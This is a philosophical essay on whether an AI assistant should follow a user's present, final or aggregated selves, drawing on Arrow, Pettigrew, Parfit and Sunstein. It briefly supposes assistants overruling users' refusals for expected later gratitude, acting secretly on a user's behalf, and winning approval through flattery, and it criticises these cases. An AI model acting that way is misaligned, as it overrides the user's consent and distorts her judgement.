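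Harman concludes that later gladness is a reason to think a choice is right, but that other facts can defeat this reason. The gladness doesn't count if it would be unreasonable, if it would come from misleading evidence or from attachment to someone, or if the person would be glad only because she couldn't identify with who she would otherwise have been. An assistant can't apply these exceptions if it knows only how the final self ranks the options and not why.

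Harman applies the same analysis to parents who are glad they didn't give their deaf baby a cochlear implant. Here she assumes that being deaf is worse than being hearing, which Howard rejects. The case of the fourteen-year-old doesn't depend on that assumption.

Pettigrew is more critical of the reasoning, and thinks it is mistaken even when someone uses it to decide to go for a run, because it ignores what the person wants now and makes the wrong comparison. Being glad you chose a means valuing a more than b by the standards you have after choosing a. Pettigrew would instead compare how much you would value a if you chose a with how much you would value b if you chose b.

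In Deborah's case, he assumes that she would value life with either child equally once she had it. The preferences of her possible later selves therefore balance out, so her present preference for waiting decides the matter. The argument would be weaker if she would come to value life with the sick child more than life with the other.

An adoption example in *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) shows why the comparison matters. The numbers represent how much each self values each life.

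| Self | Life without a child | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Present self | 120 | 128 |
| Later self, after adopting | 8 | 12 |
| Later self, after not adopting | 120 | 128 |

Every self prefers life as a parent, so adopting is the only self-endorsed option, and the present-self and final-self rules both recommend it. But if the person adopts, they will value their life at only 12, and if they don't, they will value it at 120. If Pettigrew's weighted average gives the present self three-quarters of the weight and the later self the rest, adopting scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99. Not adopting scores 120, so the weighted average favors not adopting.

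This conclusion has difficulties too. Ranking parenthood lower violates weak Pareto, because all the selves prefer it whichever way the person chooses. Pettigrew also has to assume that one self's 12 and another's 120 are on the same scale. Arrow thought such comparisons between different people made no sense, and anyone who thinks the same about comparisons between selves can't use them to overrule a unanimous preference.

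Pettigrew doesn't think Cheragh's predictable regret creates a special problem. He thinks she should compare how much she would value her life after writing the novel, by her new standards, with how much she would value it without the novel, by her old ones. She should also consider her present wishes. The calculation doesn't include whether she will wish she had chosen differently.

### Nudges that produce their own approval

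A similar problem arises in public policy. A nudge influences what people choose without removing any options, for instance by listing the healthy dishes first on a menu. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2008 that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew takes this to mean that the person would approve of the nudge afterwards, given all the relevant evidence, unlimited time to reflect and no irrational ways of thinking.

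In some cases, people would approve of whatever they were nudged towards. Sunstein imagines Mary, whose default health plan is cheap but basic, and she prefers it. In a parallel world, her default plan is expensive and comprehensive, and she prefers that one. He also imagines Thomas, who is unsure whether to have an operation. His doctor recommends it, emphasising what he could lose by refusing, and Thomas agrees. In a parallel world, the doctor argues against the operation in the same way, and Thomas agrees with that too. An assistant is often in the doctor's position, since it gives advice and chooses how to present it.

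Sunstein recognises that this is uncomfortable and mentions the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the hero comes to love Big Brother. But he notes that the test still rules out some nudges. He describes Gretchen, who starts eating salads after her employer rearranges the cafeteria, and likes them. If she hadn't liked them, the nudge would have failed the test. When several nudges pass, Sunstein suggests directly investigating which improves people's welfare, or seeing what well-informed people choose when they have to make an active choice. Both methods go beyond people's approval after the fact, which doesn't distinguish between the two worlds in Mary's case.

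Paul and Sunstein later objected that when a nudge leads someone to a transformative experience, which changes their values, the person may approve of the nudge only because it changed them. In the more recent *As Judged by Themselves* (2025), they describe the test as indeterminate in these cases, because people might be happy with either choice. They think considering welfare might resolve this, but they acknowledge serious questions about whether such different lives can be compared.

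In another of Pettigrew's examples, someone values a life without children at 12 and life as a parent at 8. The government nudges them to adopt. They come to value life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 4, so they approve of the nudge. Pettigrew thinks it is wrong to call this nudge legitimate.

Requiring the person's approval both before and after the nudge would block this nudge, because the person doesn't initially want to adopt. But it would allow a nudge towards adoption in the earlier example, where every self preferred being a parent and adopting still led to a life the person hardly valued. Pettigrew therefore requires that, at both times, the nudge be better according to the weighted average of all the person's selves, using the weights the person gives those selves at that time.

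With the same weights as before, adopting scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, against 12 for not adopting. The nudge therefore passes Pettigrew's test, although he had first called it illegitimate. It would fail only if the present self gave the later self less than a thirtieth of the total weight, so a nudge can still pass partly because of the approval it produces, if that approval is strong enough. In his book, Pettigrew limits this effect by reducing a later self's weight as its values move further from the present self's. To apply the test, the government must also know what weights people give their selves, which he admits is hard to find out.

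### Counting only preferences the assistant didn't influence

A designer could try to repair the final-self rule by counting only the final preferences that users reach without the assistant's influence. Harman discusses a similar idea, which the philosopher Caspar Hare put to her, that you can't justify an action by appealing to a fact that depends on your doing it.

Suppose the assistant disregards any final preference that depends on what it does. It then can't steer a user towards conspiracy videos and justify this by her new taste for them, and it can still follow Fernando's preference for leaving money to his children, because he will have that preference anyway. But under this restriction the assistant has no guidance about Cheragh or Deborah, because their final preferences depend on the choice it is supposed to help with.

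The assistant could instead ask what the user would have ended up wanting if it had done nothing. Whether Deborah would have conceived now or waited, she would have ended up preferring the choice she made, so under this rule the assistant should help her do whatever she would have done on her own.

With Cheragh, it does the opposite. If she wouldn't have written the novel, she would have ended up wishing she had, so the assistant should persuade her to write it. If she would have written it, the assistant should persuade her not to. In both cases she will regret following its advice.

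This version also weakens the case for obeying the final self. If the assistant persuades Cheragh to write the novel, it is following the preference of a Cheragh who never wrote it. That self never exists, so she doesn't live with the result or know how the book turned out, and following her can mean overruling all of Cheragh's actual selves, as the idealised-self rule sometimes does.

Another of Harman's objections to Hare's principle is that there might be bad choices a person would prefer whatever she did. Harman leaves open whether such cases exist, but Pettigrew's first adoption example may be one. The later self prefers being a parent whether or not the person adopts, so the repair doesn't exclude that preference. The assistant would still recommend adopting, even though the person would end up valuing their life at 12 instead of 120.

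The repair also excludes influence that people want. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued frivolity a little more. He is sure that spending more time with his friend Gail would help. If he asked an assistant to arrange this and it worked, the assistant would have to ignore the preferences he had asked it to help him develop. It would also have to ignore a user's love of Schubert if she acquired it through piano lessons from the assistant. If the assistant had given Jonathan the warnings about using his phone, it would have to ignore his change of mind too.

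Some influence may be unavoidable. Daniel Hausman points to the finding in behavioural economics that people construct their preferences when they face a choice, rather than having a stable ranking of their options. An assistant has to present options in some order, and the order can affect what the user chooses. In an experiment Pettigrew cites, the psychologists Dana Carney and Mahzarin Banaji showed people two consumer products in quick succession and found that they were more likely to choose the first. If a user has no preference until she sees the assistant's list, the assistant can't follow a preference that it hasn't influenced.

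The designer could allow influences that users endorse when they later reflect on how they came to have their preferences. Many liberal philosophers think this kind of endorsement is enough for autonomy. But Pettigrew points out that someone the government nudged into becoming a parent could endorse their new preferences in this way. He objects instead that governments shouldn't have this power over people's aims, and he suggests that the same may apply to any "actor with very significant power over my life". An assistant that manages someone's money, messages and plans could fit that description.

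Pettigrew is more sympathetic to a nudge when people haven't formed a preference but would have formed the one it promotes if they had considered the question. This standard would allow some teaching, but not teaching that leads people to value things they wouldn't have chosen to value beforehand. The designer could instead require the user's consent in advance, which would allow both the piano lessons and Giang's evenings with Gail. But the present self would then decide which influences may shape the final self, and so which final preferences the assistant may follow.

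## Whether the ban on dictators applies within one life

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that non-dictatorship has attracted very little attention in the literature on Arrow's theorem. The condition hardly seems to need a defence when the voters are citizens, but it does when they are a single user's selves, because a person who does what she wants today isn't obviously tyrannising anyone.

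### Arrow's reasons

The only reason Arrow gave specifically for excluding dictators was that he wanted to construct collective methods of choice. At the start of his 1950 paper, he separated methods that combine many people's tastes, such as voting and markets, from dictatorship and convention, which don't. An ideal dictatorship has "but one will involved in choice", so there is no conflict of wills to resolve. Arrow didn't think this made dictatorship irrational. A dictator can be as consistent as any individual, and Arrow wanted to know whether a group could be too.

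This explains what Arrow was studying, but not what is wrong with a dictator. A designer who has already decided to combine the preferences of all the user's selves will exclude rules that follow only one of them, but the explanation doesn't help a designer decide whether to combine them.

Arrow also said that his five conditions together express "citizens' sovereignty and rationality". By rationality he meant that the group's ranking should be an ordering, which matters within one life too. In the earlier career example, a majority of the selves prefer librarian to ranger, ranger to police officer and police officer to librarian. If the assistant compares librarian with ranger first and then compares the winner with police officer, it chooses police officer. If it starts with ranger and police officer, it chooses librarian. The user's career would depend on the order of the comparisons.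 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow later defended transitivity because it prevents this kind of dependence. A dictatorship never has this problem, so rationality is no reason to ban dictators.

Citizens' sovereignty doesn't clearly give a reason to apply the ban within one life either. Arrow used the phrase in particular for the two 1950 conditions that weak Pareto later replaced. The present-self rule meets both, because moving an option up in any self's ordering never moves it down in the result, and the assistant will adopt any ranking that the present self adopts.

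A more promising reason for the ban comes from the utilitarian tradition in which Arrow placed his problem. Jeremy Bentham and his followers held that the good of society is in some sense a composite of what individuals desire. If a user's good is likewise a composite of what her selves desire, an assistant that consults only one of them ignores part of her good. A defender of the present-self rule can reply that a desire the user gave up years ago contributes nothing to her good now. So the case for the ban depends on whether the assistant has any obligation to consider the other selves' preferences.

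### One will or several

*Conflict and Social Agency* (Levi, 1982) quotes a different objection to Arrow, from the economist James Buchanan. Buchanan thought that calling a society rational or irrational meant treating it as a being that exists apart from its members. This worry largely disappears with a single person. A user has one body, one bank account and one set of legal obligations, so it makes sense to ask whether her choices fit together.

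A person's will in March may differ from her will in June, so she may not have the single will that would make "one will involved in choice" a description of ordinary life rather than tyranny. If she is more than any one of her selves, the claim that only the present self's will is hers needs further argument.

Economists who assume that each person has a single set of true preferences disagree about when she has them. Krügel and Uhl (2021), in *The Behavioral Economics of Intrapersonal Conflict*, compare two bodies of research. When people abandon a plan because a temptation is close, economists usually side with the preference people had when planning. When people's wants change because of hunger or a change in the weather, economists usually side with the preference people have when they consume the product. Since an outside observer often can't tell which kind of change occurred, Krügel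 and Uhl conclude that this approach can justify almost any paternalistic intervention.

Krügel and Uhl discuss an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998), in which office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Workers who were hungry when they chose picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who had eaten. The researchers let everyone choose again when the snacks arrived, without having warned them, and concluded that people had wrongly projected their current appetite onto the following week. Krügel and Uhl suggest another explanation. A worker who chose an apple after lunch may have known that she would want chocolate when she was hungry, disapproved, and tried to overrule her later self. They know of no earlier study that could rule out this explanation.

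If the workers only mispredicted, their selves were not in conflict. The earlier self wanted to give the later self what it would want, and an assistant could help by forecasting better. The ban on dictators matters only if the selves disagree. Even then, accepting that a person contains several conflicting selves doesn't commit anyone to the ban. Krügel and Uhl think that accepting conflicting selves would lead outsiders to interfere less with how people manage themselves, and when outsiders stay out, the present self usually decides.

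### Temporal neutrality

The most general argument for protecting the other selves is that a self's position in time is not a reason to give it more or less weight. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick held that a person should care equally about every part of her life, and so should not prefer a smaller good now to a greater one later merely because it comes sooner. Thomas Nagel defended a related view in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He argued that if you will be in Rome in six weeks and will then have a reason to speak Italian, you have a reason to start learning it now, whether or not you want to. Nagel thought that someone who doesn't see this fails to recognise the present as just one time among others in her life.

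Neither rule looks neutral, because each gives one time special treatment. The present-self rule gives a preference complete authority on Monday and none on Tuesday, even if only the date has changed. The final-self rule favors the last time over all earlier ones.

Sidgwick's principle, however, is about how much a person's good at each time matters, not whose preferences an assistant should follow. If the present self cared equally about every part of the user's life, the present-self rule would produce neutral decisions. Temporal neutrality still counts against the rule because the rule makes the present self a dictator, whose preferences prevail in every profile, including those in which it cares about nothing beyond this afternoon.

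Nagel also saw a limit to the argument. He considered someone who now values risk, spontaneity and strong emotions but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. She might regard both sets of values as preferences, so that each gives her reasons. Or she might be convinced that her later values will be worthless, and so not think they give her any reason. If temporal neutrality supports the ban on dictators, it does so more clearly for a change in taste, such as coming to prefer quiet holidays, than for a change in moral conviction.

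### Future selves compared with other people

Sidgwick saw that neutrality between times raises the question of why someone who needn't care about other people's feelings must care about her own future feelings. Parfit takes up this question in *Reasons and Persons*, where he describes a boy who starts smoking though he knows it may make him suffer greatly in fifty years. The boy hardly cares, and his attitude to his future self is in some ways like an attitude to another person. Parfit concludes that great imprudence is morally wrong, and that we shouldn't do to our future selves what it would be wrong to do to other people.

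An assistant that ordered the boy's cigarettes would be helping him to harm someone who can't object. But the comparison with other people supports a rule against serious harm, which is different from the ban on dictators. It is wrong to poison your neighbours, but they don't get a vote on what you have for dinner. If future selves are like neighbours, the assistant should refuse to do them serious harm and can otherwise do what its present user wants. Under this rule the present self isn't a dictator, because it loses whenever it wants something seriously harmful, but the later selves have no say in anything else.

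Pettigrew wants future selves to have more than protection. He contrasts the present-self rule with a theory that he thinks makes the opposite mistake. Under that theory, people should always change their values if they would then get more of what they came to value. A music lover who lives far from any concert hall should therefore learn to love television instead, if she can. Under the present-self rule, she may give up her current values only if doing so would serve them. Pettigrew thinks the right answer lies between the two. He recommends that Aneri weigh the values she has at different times, which a dictator would rule out, and he thinks it also matters which of those values she has now.

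A defender of the present-self rule can reply that Aneri might do the weighing herself. If she thinks her future values matter, her present preference between the careers already reflects them, and the assistant only has to follow it. The two approaches can lead to different choices when she gives her future values little or no weight. The two sides disagree about whether that would be a mistake, so Pettigrew's argument will persuade only people who share his judgment about such cases.

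Removing the dictator wouldn't be enough for Pettigrew's purposes either, because his weighing needs comparable strengths of preference, and non-dictatorship doesn't supply them.

### The separateness of persons

The best-known argument for treating lives and societies differently comes from John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he objected that utilitarians apply to a whole society reasoning that makes sense for one person. Someone can sensibly have a painful operation today to be healthy next year, because she will get the benefit herself. But when one person suffers so that another can benefit, the first gets nothing in return. Rawls therefore accused utilitarians of not taking the distinction between persons seriously.

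This distinction has no obvious counterpart among a user's selves, because they share one life. A later self inherits the results of what earlier selves chose. If today's user gives up her evenings to train as a nurse, her later self has both the tiredness and the qualification. A citizen who loses out under a dictator has no such compensation, because he does not later become the dictator.

But Rawls's argument supports trade-offs within a life, and a dictatorship doesn't make trade-offs. A person who accepts an operation for the sake of next year gives weight to both the present and the future. An assistant that follows only her present self will cancel the operation if that self fears pain and is indifferent to next year. Rawls agreed with Sidgwick that a rational person has an impartial concern for all parts of her life. His distinction supports averaging the selves' preferences more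 than following one self alone.

How much a later self inherits also depends on the decision. Savings and skills last, but the pleasure of a cigarette ends long before the illness begins. Parfit's smoker at sixty-five has damaged lungs and perhaps some pleasant memories. Earlier selves inherit nothing from later ones. If the assistant makes a young user work every weekend because her final self will be grateful, she can never get those weekends back. She gains only if she already cares about the later success, as an ambitious student might.

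### Selves that never meet

Citizens live at the same time as their dictator, so they can argue with him, organise against him and resent being ignored. A user's selves never exist at the same time, so they can't deliberate together, and none can object while another gives orders. If dictatorship is wrong because one person silences others who are there to be heard, a deference rule isn't wrong for that reason.

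One reply is that people who can't speak up may need more protection. Parents make decisions for babies, and nobody thinks that leaves them free to ignore the babies' interests. This example shows that absence doesn't cancel a claim, but not that absent selves have the same claim as present citizens. Babies, too, usually have a claim to care and protection rather than to a share in decisions.

Only the present self can act, since the past selves are gone and the future ones haven't arrived. A defender of the present-self rule may cite this, but being able to act doesn't confer authority. An executor who sells a house under a dead woman's will is the only one who can sign the papers, and she still has to follow the will. An assistant can likewise act today on records of what its user wanted last year and forecasts of what she will want next year. Other reasons to favour the present self, if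 strong enough, could justify a dictatorship even if the other selves have some claim.

### Hurley's objection

Susan Hurley objected to using Arrow's framework within a person, arguing that a moral value can rank given options in only one way. *Plural identities and preference formation* connects her argument with supervenience, the principle that value depends on facts, so two options can't differ in value unless they also differ in some other way. The facts about the options therefore settle how each value ranks them, leaving only one profile to consider.

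If the objection applied to selves, it would affect the ban on dictators as well as the theorem. With only one possible profile, any self that agreed with the entire final ranking would count as a dictator. The ban would then mean that no self could be right about everything, which is an odd requirement.

The objection has little force if a designer defines selves by time, because each self could have had other preferences. It has more force if the designer defines them by what they want. If "the musician in Blandine" means the part of her that wants to play in a band, that part couldn't have preferred physics.

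Future selves can fall between these cases. A designer may identify one of Aneri's future selves as the person she will be after ten years in the police. That person is likely to value conformity, which makes some profiles improbable, but they are still possible because some police officers hate conformity. *Plural identities and preference formation* suggests starting with every possible profile and restricting the range step by step to see which restrictions remove a difficulty. This suits a designer who doesn't yet know how well a career will predict a person's values.

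### What theories of identity imply

Mitrouchev and Buonomo think these disputes should start by asking what makes a person's selves the same individual, before asking which self has authority. They examine rules that follow the present self, the first self or the majority of selves, and a rule that gives extra weight to selves with some special quality. All four seem arbitrary without an account of what connects the selves.

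They illustrate the point with John, a young academic who first prefers to continue his career and later prefers to drop everything and travel. The table gives four theories of what makes John one individual over time and the conclusion each might support.

| Theory | What connects John's selves | Possible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | Memories, beliefs, desires or preferences | If his rational preference is for the career, quitting was a mistake |
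| Physical | The continuity of his living body | Little guidance about his preferences |
| Narrative | The story in which he makes sense of his life | The career was better for him at first, and travel was better later |
| Sociological | Social relations, norms and habits | If his personal values should prevail over social pressure, travel was better throughout |

The psychological theory could support giving one self authority over the rest, if only that self had rational preferences. The narrative theory's conclusion looks more like the present-self rule, since what is better for John changes when his preference changes. Neither result favours the ban on dictators. But Mitrouchev and Buonomo find no consensus among philosophers about which theory is correct, and raise difficulties for each. For instance, the narrative theory is supposed to explain what makes someone a single person, but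 it seems to assume a single person who tells the story.

Even a correct theory of identity wouldn't settle which self has authority. On every theory in the table, all of John's selves belong to John, so belonging to him can't give one self authority over another. The conclusions about his career also depend on other judgments, such as which of his preferences is rational or whether his values should outweigh social pressure. Mitrouchev and Buonomo accept that they haven't shown which choice is best for John. They claim only that, with a theory of identity, we would know what kind of reason to look for.

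Suppose instead that John's selves are not the same individual in any sense that matters. They would then be most like separate citizens, and the ban on dictators might seem to follow. But an assistant John hired would also have less reason to consult his later selves, because they would be strangers to the self who hired it. Someone who wants the assistant to consider John's whole life needs his selves to be separate enough to have competing claims, but connected enough for one assistant to owe something to all of them.

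### A 99 per cent weight on the present self

If the ban does apply, it excludes very little. Pettigrew classifies it as a negative dependence principle, which forbids the final ranking from depending on some particular thing alone. It doesn't guarantee any self a share of influence. If an assistant added up the Borda points of the earlier and present selves and ignored all future selves, no single self would be a dictator, but the user's future preferences would count for nothing.

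Weighted averages make the point more sharply. Let the present self and one other self assign each option a utility between 0 and 1, and let the rule give the present self a weight of w and the other self 1 − w. Suppose the present self prefers x to y by an amount a, and the other self prefers y to x by an amount b. Then y wins if

(1 − w)b > wa.

The present self is not a dictator even with 99 per cent of the weight. If it prefers x by 0.005 and the other self prefers y by 1, the weighted preferences are 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.00495 for x and 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 for y, so y wins.

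The other self can win only when it cares a lot and the present self hardly cares. Since b can't be larger than 1, the present self always wins if a is greater than (1 − w)/w. The table shows this limit for several weights.

| Weight on the present self | Strength of preference above which it always wins |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | It has no such guarantee |
| 75 per cent | 0.333 |
| 90 per cent | 0.111 |
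| 99 per cent | 0.0101 |
| 100 per cent | 0 |

If a and b were independent and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, a present self with 99 per cent of the weight would lose about one disagreement in 200. That would hardly satisfy a user who objects that her assistant always sacrifices her future to her present.

Whether this rule has a dictator can depend on rounding. If the assistant records utilities in steps of 0.01, the present self's weakest strict preference contributes 0.0099, and the other self can outweigh it by contributing its maximum of 0.01. If the steps are 0.02, the weakest preference contributes 0.0198, which the other self can't outweigh, so the present self is a dictator. It would be strange if the second version seriously wronged the user's other selves and the first didn't.

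### Equal treatment of selves

People who dislike present-self domination object mostly to its degree, so they need a stronger condition than non-dictatorship. The obvious candidate is anonymity, which requires that the result stay the same if any two selves exchange preferences. Anonymity excludes dictators because, if a dictator exchanged preferences with another self, the dictator's old preference would still have to prevail, even over the dictator's new one.

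It also excludes giving the present self 99 per cent of the weight. Suppose the present self prefers x by 0.5 and the other self prefers y by 1. Then x wins by 0.495 to 0.01. If the selves swap preferences, y wins by 0.99 to 0.005. With equal weights, y wins both times.

The best support for anonymity is temporal neutrality. If a preference's date is never a reason to give it more or less weight, swapping preferences between dates should not change the result. But selves also differ in other ways, such as how much they know, and few people would give the user at five an equal vote on a pension. Mitrouchev and Buonomo point out that majority rule assumes equal weights and that no one has to accept this assumption. They also consider counting only a "mature and reasonable" period, such as the years from thirty to forty. But one person may understand her life best at 24 and another at 67, and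 a person's preferences can still conflict within the chosen period.

Equal treatment also depends on how the designer divides up a life. Suppose Blandine wanted to be a musician for ten years and has wanted to be a physicist for one. Her selves so far include ten musicians and one physicist if each year counts as a self, but only one of each if each settled period does. Anonymity requires the assistant to treat the selves on its list alike, but it doesn't determine how to make the list. This problem doesn't arise with citizens, because each voter is already one person.

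It is also hard to exchange preferences with a self whose existence depends on the decision, such as Aneri after ten years in the police. We could compare her with the Aneri who has spent ten years in conservation, but only one of them will live with the consequences. To define an anonymous rule, we have to decide whether both count, and whether a self that probably won't exist should count as much as one that certainly will.

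Other ways of spreading power have their own problems. *Plural identities and preference formation* considers parts of a person that leave some options unranked. It requires the person's overall preference to put x above y whenever one part prefers x to y and no other part ranks the two. Even this modest requirement can fail with two selves and four careers. Suppose the present self prefers librarian to ranger and police officer to carpenter, and the later self prefers ranger to police officer and carpenter to librarian. Neither ranks any other pair. Following each unopposed preference puts librarian above ranger, ranger above police officer, police officer above carpenter, and carpenter above librarian. These preferences form a cycle, so the assistant can't turn them into an ordering.

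This particular circle can't arise if each self ranks every option and its preferences are transitive. But a user who has never compared carpentry with police work may have no ranking of the two, and an assistant would have to supply one before it could apply Arrow's framework.

A designer could also limit the present self's weight without making all the selves' weights equal. With a limit of 75 per cent and one other self, a present preference of 0.3 can lose to a sufficiently strong opposing preference, but one of 0.4 can't. Neither non-dictatorship nor anonymity determines where to set such a limit, so the designer would have to decide how much more the present self's preferences should count than the others', and why.

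## The case for following the present self

A designer who adopts the present-self rule needs a reason to disregard the user's other selves whenever they disagree with the present one, not just a reason to give the present self more weight. Defenders of the rule can appeal to the nature of deliberation, the importance of consent, and the limits on what an assistant can know about its user's future. They can also point out that the other selves' interests can still count even if only the present self gives the instructions.

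### Deliberating from the present

The philosopher Bernard Williams wrote that "the correct perspective on one's life is from now". Anyone making a decision has to use the beliefs and values she has at the time. This is a stronger claim than that only the present self can act, since an executor acts in the present but can put aside her own view about selling a house and follow the dead woman's wishes. Someone deciding how to live can't put aside all her values, because she would need some value to choose which others to adopt.

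In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares values with beliefs. You can say that you used to believe something false, or that you may one day stop believing something true, but you can't honestly say that something is true and that you don't now believe it. In the same way, he argues, someone who thinks her future values will be worthless can't rationally give them the same weight as her present values.

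The prospect of growing wiser need not be a reason to override the present self. Parfit points out that if you know what you will later think and already believe it will be better justified, you have in effect changed your mind. People's judgment also gets worse, and he mentions poets whose choices deteriorate with each new edition of their *Selected Poems*. His first point doesn't cover a user who expects to become wiser about money but has no idea what she will then think. If her assistant can predict her later view, it can tell her, and she can decide whether to adopt it now.

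The more serious difficulty is that the assistant doesn't share the user's standpoint. She can't deliberate from outside her present values, but the assistant can take any self's ordering as its guide, as the executor does. A defender of the rule can answer that the assistant is acting for her, so it should ask what she would ask if she were doing the job herself. That answer is convincing for booking a train, but less so for managing her pension for forty years, where the assistant resembles a trustee, who has to think about a beneficiary's whole future.

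### Favouring one person but no particular time

Parfit also argues against the Self-interest Theory, the view that each person has most reason to do whatever would make their own life go best, counting all its parts equally. He thinks the theory occupies an unstable position between two rivals.

| Theory | Can you give priority to yourself over other people? | Can you give priority to your present aims over your aims at other times? |
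|---|---|---|
| Impartial benevolence | No | No |
| Self-interest Theory | Yes | No |
| Present-aim Theory | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a believer in the Self-interest Theory refuses to sacrifice her happiness for strangers. She says she is asking what she has reason to do, and that a reason for them needn't be a reason for her. A Present-aim theorist can reply that she is also asking what she has reason to do now. The word "now" refers to one time just as "I" refers to one person, so if a reason can hold for her and not for others, it can hold for her today and not in twenty years. If she insists that reasons hold at all times, a believer in impartial benevolence can ask why they don't also hold for all people.

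Parfit uses his own life to test the view that the date of a desire makes no difference. From the age of seven until he was twenty-four, he most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later stopped wanting it. He did stop, although he thought no less of poetry. On that view, his seventeen years of wanting to be a poet give him some reason to write poems that he has no wish to write.

One reply is that every future time will eventually be "now" for you, but nobody else will ever be "me". Parfit grants that this has some force but denies that it saves the Self-interest Theory, because the Critical version of the Present-aim Theory can accommodate it. That version holds that some desires are irrational and others may be rationally required, so it can require people to care equally about every part of their lives while allowing them to care more about something else, such as morality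 or their work.

Parfit's example of an irrational desire is a man who cares about his pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation on Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday, and under the present-self rule his assistant books the Tuesday operation. The rule therefore corresponds to the Instrumental version of the present-aim theory, under which people should do whatever best fulfils their actual desires. Parfit rejects that version in favour of the Critical one, which gives the man no reason to prefer Tuesday.

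An assistant's reasons also differ from a person's. A family lawyer favours her client over strangers because the client hired her, and she can still plan for the client's old age as carefully as for next year. This combination is stable, and a designer can likewise build an assistant that works for one user and treats all her selves equally. Parfit's argument would count against this design only if the assistant adopted its user's reasons for acting as its own, which is also an assumption of the argument from the practical standpoint.

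### Consent and later approval

The argument from consent doesn't need that assumption, because it concerns what one party may do to another. Suppose a competent user tells her assistant not to do something, and the assistant does it anyway because she will be grateful. Her later gratitude would have to justify an act she had refused to allow.

Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, gives a case in which later approval does not seem to justify a nudge. Thaler and Sunstein's "as judged by themselves" test gives sensible results when a government encourages people to have a flu jab and they don't much care either way. Pettigrew then imagines that he is firmly against adopting a child, because he would have much less time for his close friends and for the evening club he helps to run for cognitively disabled adults. His government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail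 until he agrees to adopt. He comes to love the child, and when he learns what the government did, he is glad of it. The nudge passes the test, but it seems incompatible with his autonomy.

When the government acted, the only answer he had given it was no. An assistant that contacted an adoption agency without telling its user, because it expected her to love the child, would be in the same position.

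Later approval isn't necessary either. *Weak Paternalism* considers interference with people whose decisions are substantially impaired. They will often be grateful, but someone we stop from crossing an unsafe bridge may condemn us for it, and his condemnation doesn't make stopping him wrong. If so, his condition when we stopped him must be what justifies the interference. Incapacity can therefore limit the present self's authority without transferring it to a later self.

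Later regret is no better as a guide. Parfit imagines borrowing a large sum to help people in great distress, knowing he will have to work for years in a profession he detests to repay it. He later becomes more vividly aware of a second group in distress, whom he can't help because of the debt. He regrets the loan because his concern has moved to them, not because he thinks they had a stronger claim. An assistant that foresaw this regret and refused to transfer the money would have prevented something he had good reason to do.

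The consent argument doesn't settle whose consent matters. Pettigrew leaves open whether autonomy belongs to each self or to the whole person. Many philosophers think removing people's options reduces their autonomy. If autonomy belongs to each self, a user who has her assistant sell her flat reduces the autonomy of all her later selves, none of whom agreed to the sale. If autonomy belongs to the whole person, a refusal by one self might not be the person's refusal.

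A defender of present-self authority can reply that the assistant can ask for the present self's consent, whereas nobody can obtain a later self's consent today. Each later self will also be able to refuse things when its turn comes, though this does little for a self who arrives after the flat has been sold. But the present self is demanding the sale, and consent protects refusals much better than demands. A patient who can stop a surgeon from operating by refusing still can't oblige him to operate by consenting. A dictator in Arrow's sense needs both powers, because its strict preference must prevail even when that requires the assistant to act.

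### What an assistant can know

An assistant can ask its user what she wants today, and she can correct it if it misunderstands her, but it has to predict what she will want in ten years. L. A. Paul and the philosopher Sarah Moss have separately objected that people can never adequately predict how a radically new kind of experience would change what they value. Susanne Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, notes that Pettigrew answers both, but she doubts for other reasons that his theory can offer much practical guidance. Even Parfit, who favours more intervention than most liberals, accepts that it is harder for other people than for the person choosing to know that the choice is a mistake.

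On its own, uncertainty justifies giving later selves less weight, which is a long way from giving them none. Suppose a user asks her assistant to sell her late father's piano. She prefers selling it to keeping it by 4 points. The assistant predicts that she will later prefer to have kept it, by 6 points. If the prediction is wrong, her later self will be as pleased with the sale as she is now. With a probability p that the prediction is right, her later self's expected preference for keeping the piano is

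6p − 4(1 − p) = 10p − 4.

If the two selves have equal weight, this outweighs her present preference when 10p − 4 > 4, or p > 0.8. A prediction that is right three times in four isn't reliable enough to justify overruling her, but one that is right nine times in ten is.

The evidence argument is stronger because the assistant itself estimates p. Under a rule that lets predictions overrule instructions, the assistant acts on its own prediction and then cites that prediction to justify the action. The user can't check the prediction at the time, but she can easily tell whether the assistant has misunderstood her present wishes.

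Sometimes nobody can check, even later, whether the assistant chose well. If a user would come to approve of whichever option the assistant chose, its prediction that she will approve always comes true. The assistant could build an excellent record without being good at finding out what is best for its users. The problem is worse if developers train it on users' approval, because flattery also wins approval.

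Critics can answer that people are unreliable judges of their own wants. The hungry office workers who chose next week's snack may have misjudged what they would want to eat, and an assistant with data on thousands of house moves may know better than its user how she will feel about hers. But the assistant can use what it knows without overruling her, for example by telling her that nine in ten people who sold a parent's piano came to regret it. If she believes this and cares about it, she will probably change her mind, and the present-self rule will give the result the critics want. If she believes it and still wants to sell, she and the assistant agree about the evidence but differ about how much her later wishes matter, so the assistant's superior knowledge is no longer a reason to obey or overrule her.

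### Giving instructions and having interests

The present self can care about its future, so following it is different from serving only its present interests. Parfit separates the Present-aim Theory from the Egoism of the Present, on which only your own good at this moment counts. Suppose you are in agony that will end for ever in one minute. Pressing a button would stop it immediately, but it would then return within a few minutes and last for fifty years. If your good consists in pleasure and the absence of pain, the Egoism of the Present implies that you should press the button, which Parfit calls absurd. Most people in agony would want to hold out for the minute, because they care now about the next fifty years.

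An assistant can therefore take instructions from one self while many selves benefit. In a 2021 essay, Pettigrew describes a similar arrangement within a person. The current self has the power to decide for the whole series of selves, which it received from the previous self and will pass on to the next. Because its decisions affect future selves, it is obliged to consider their values, and it may have a similar obligation to past selves whose sacrifices benefit it. He thinks the current self may be allowed to give its own values a bit more weight.

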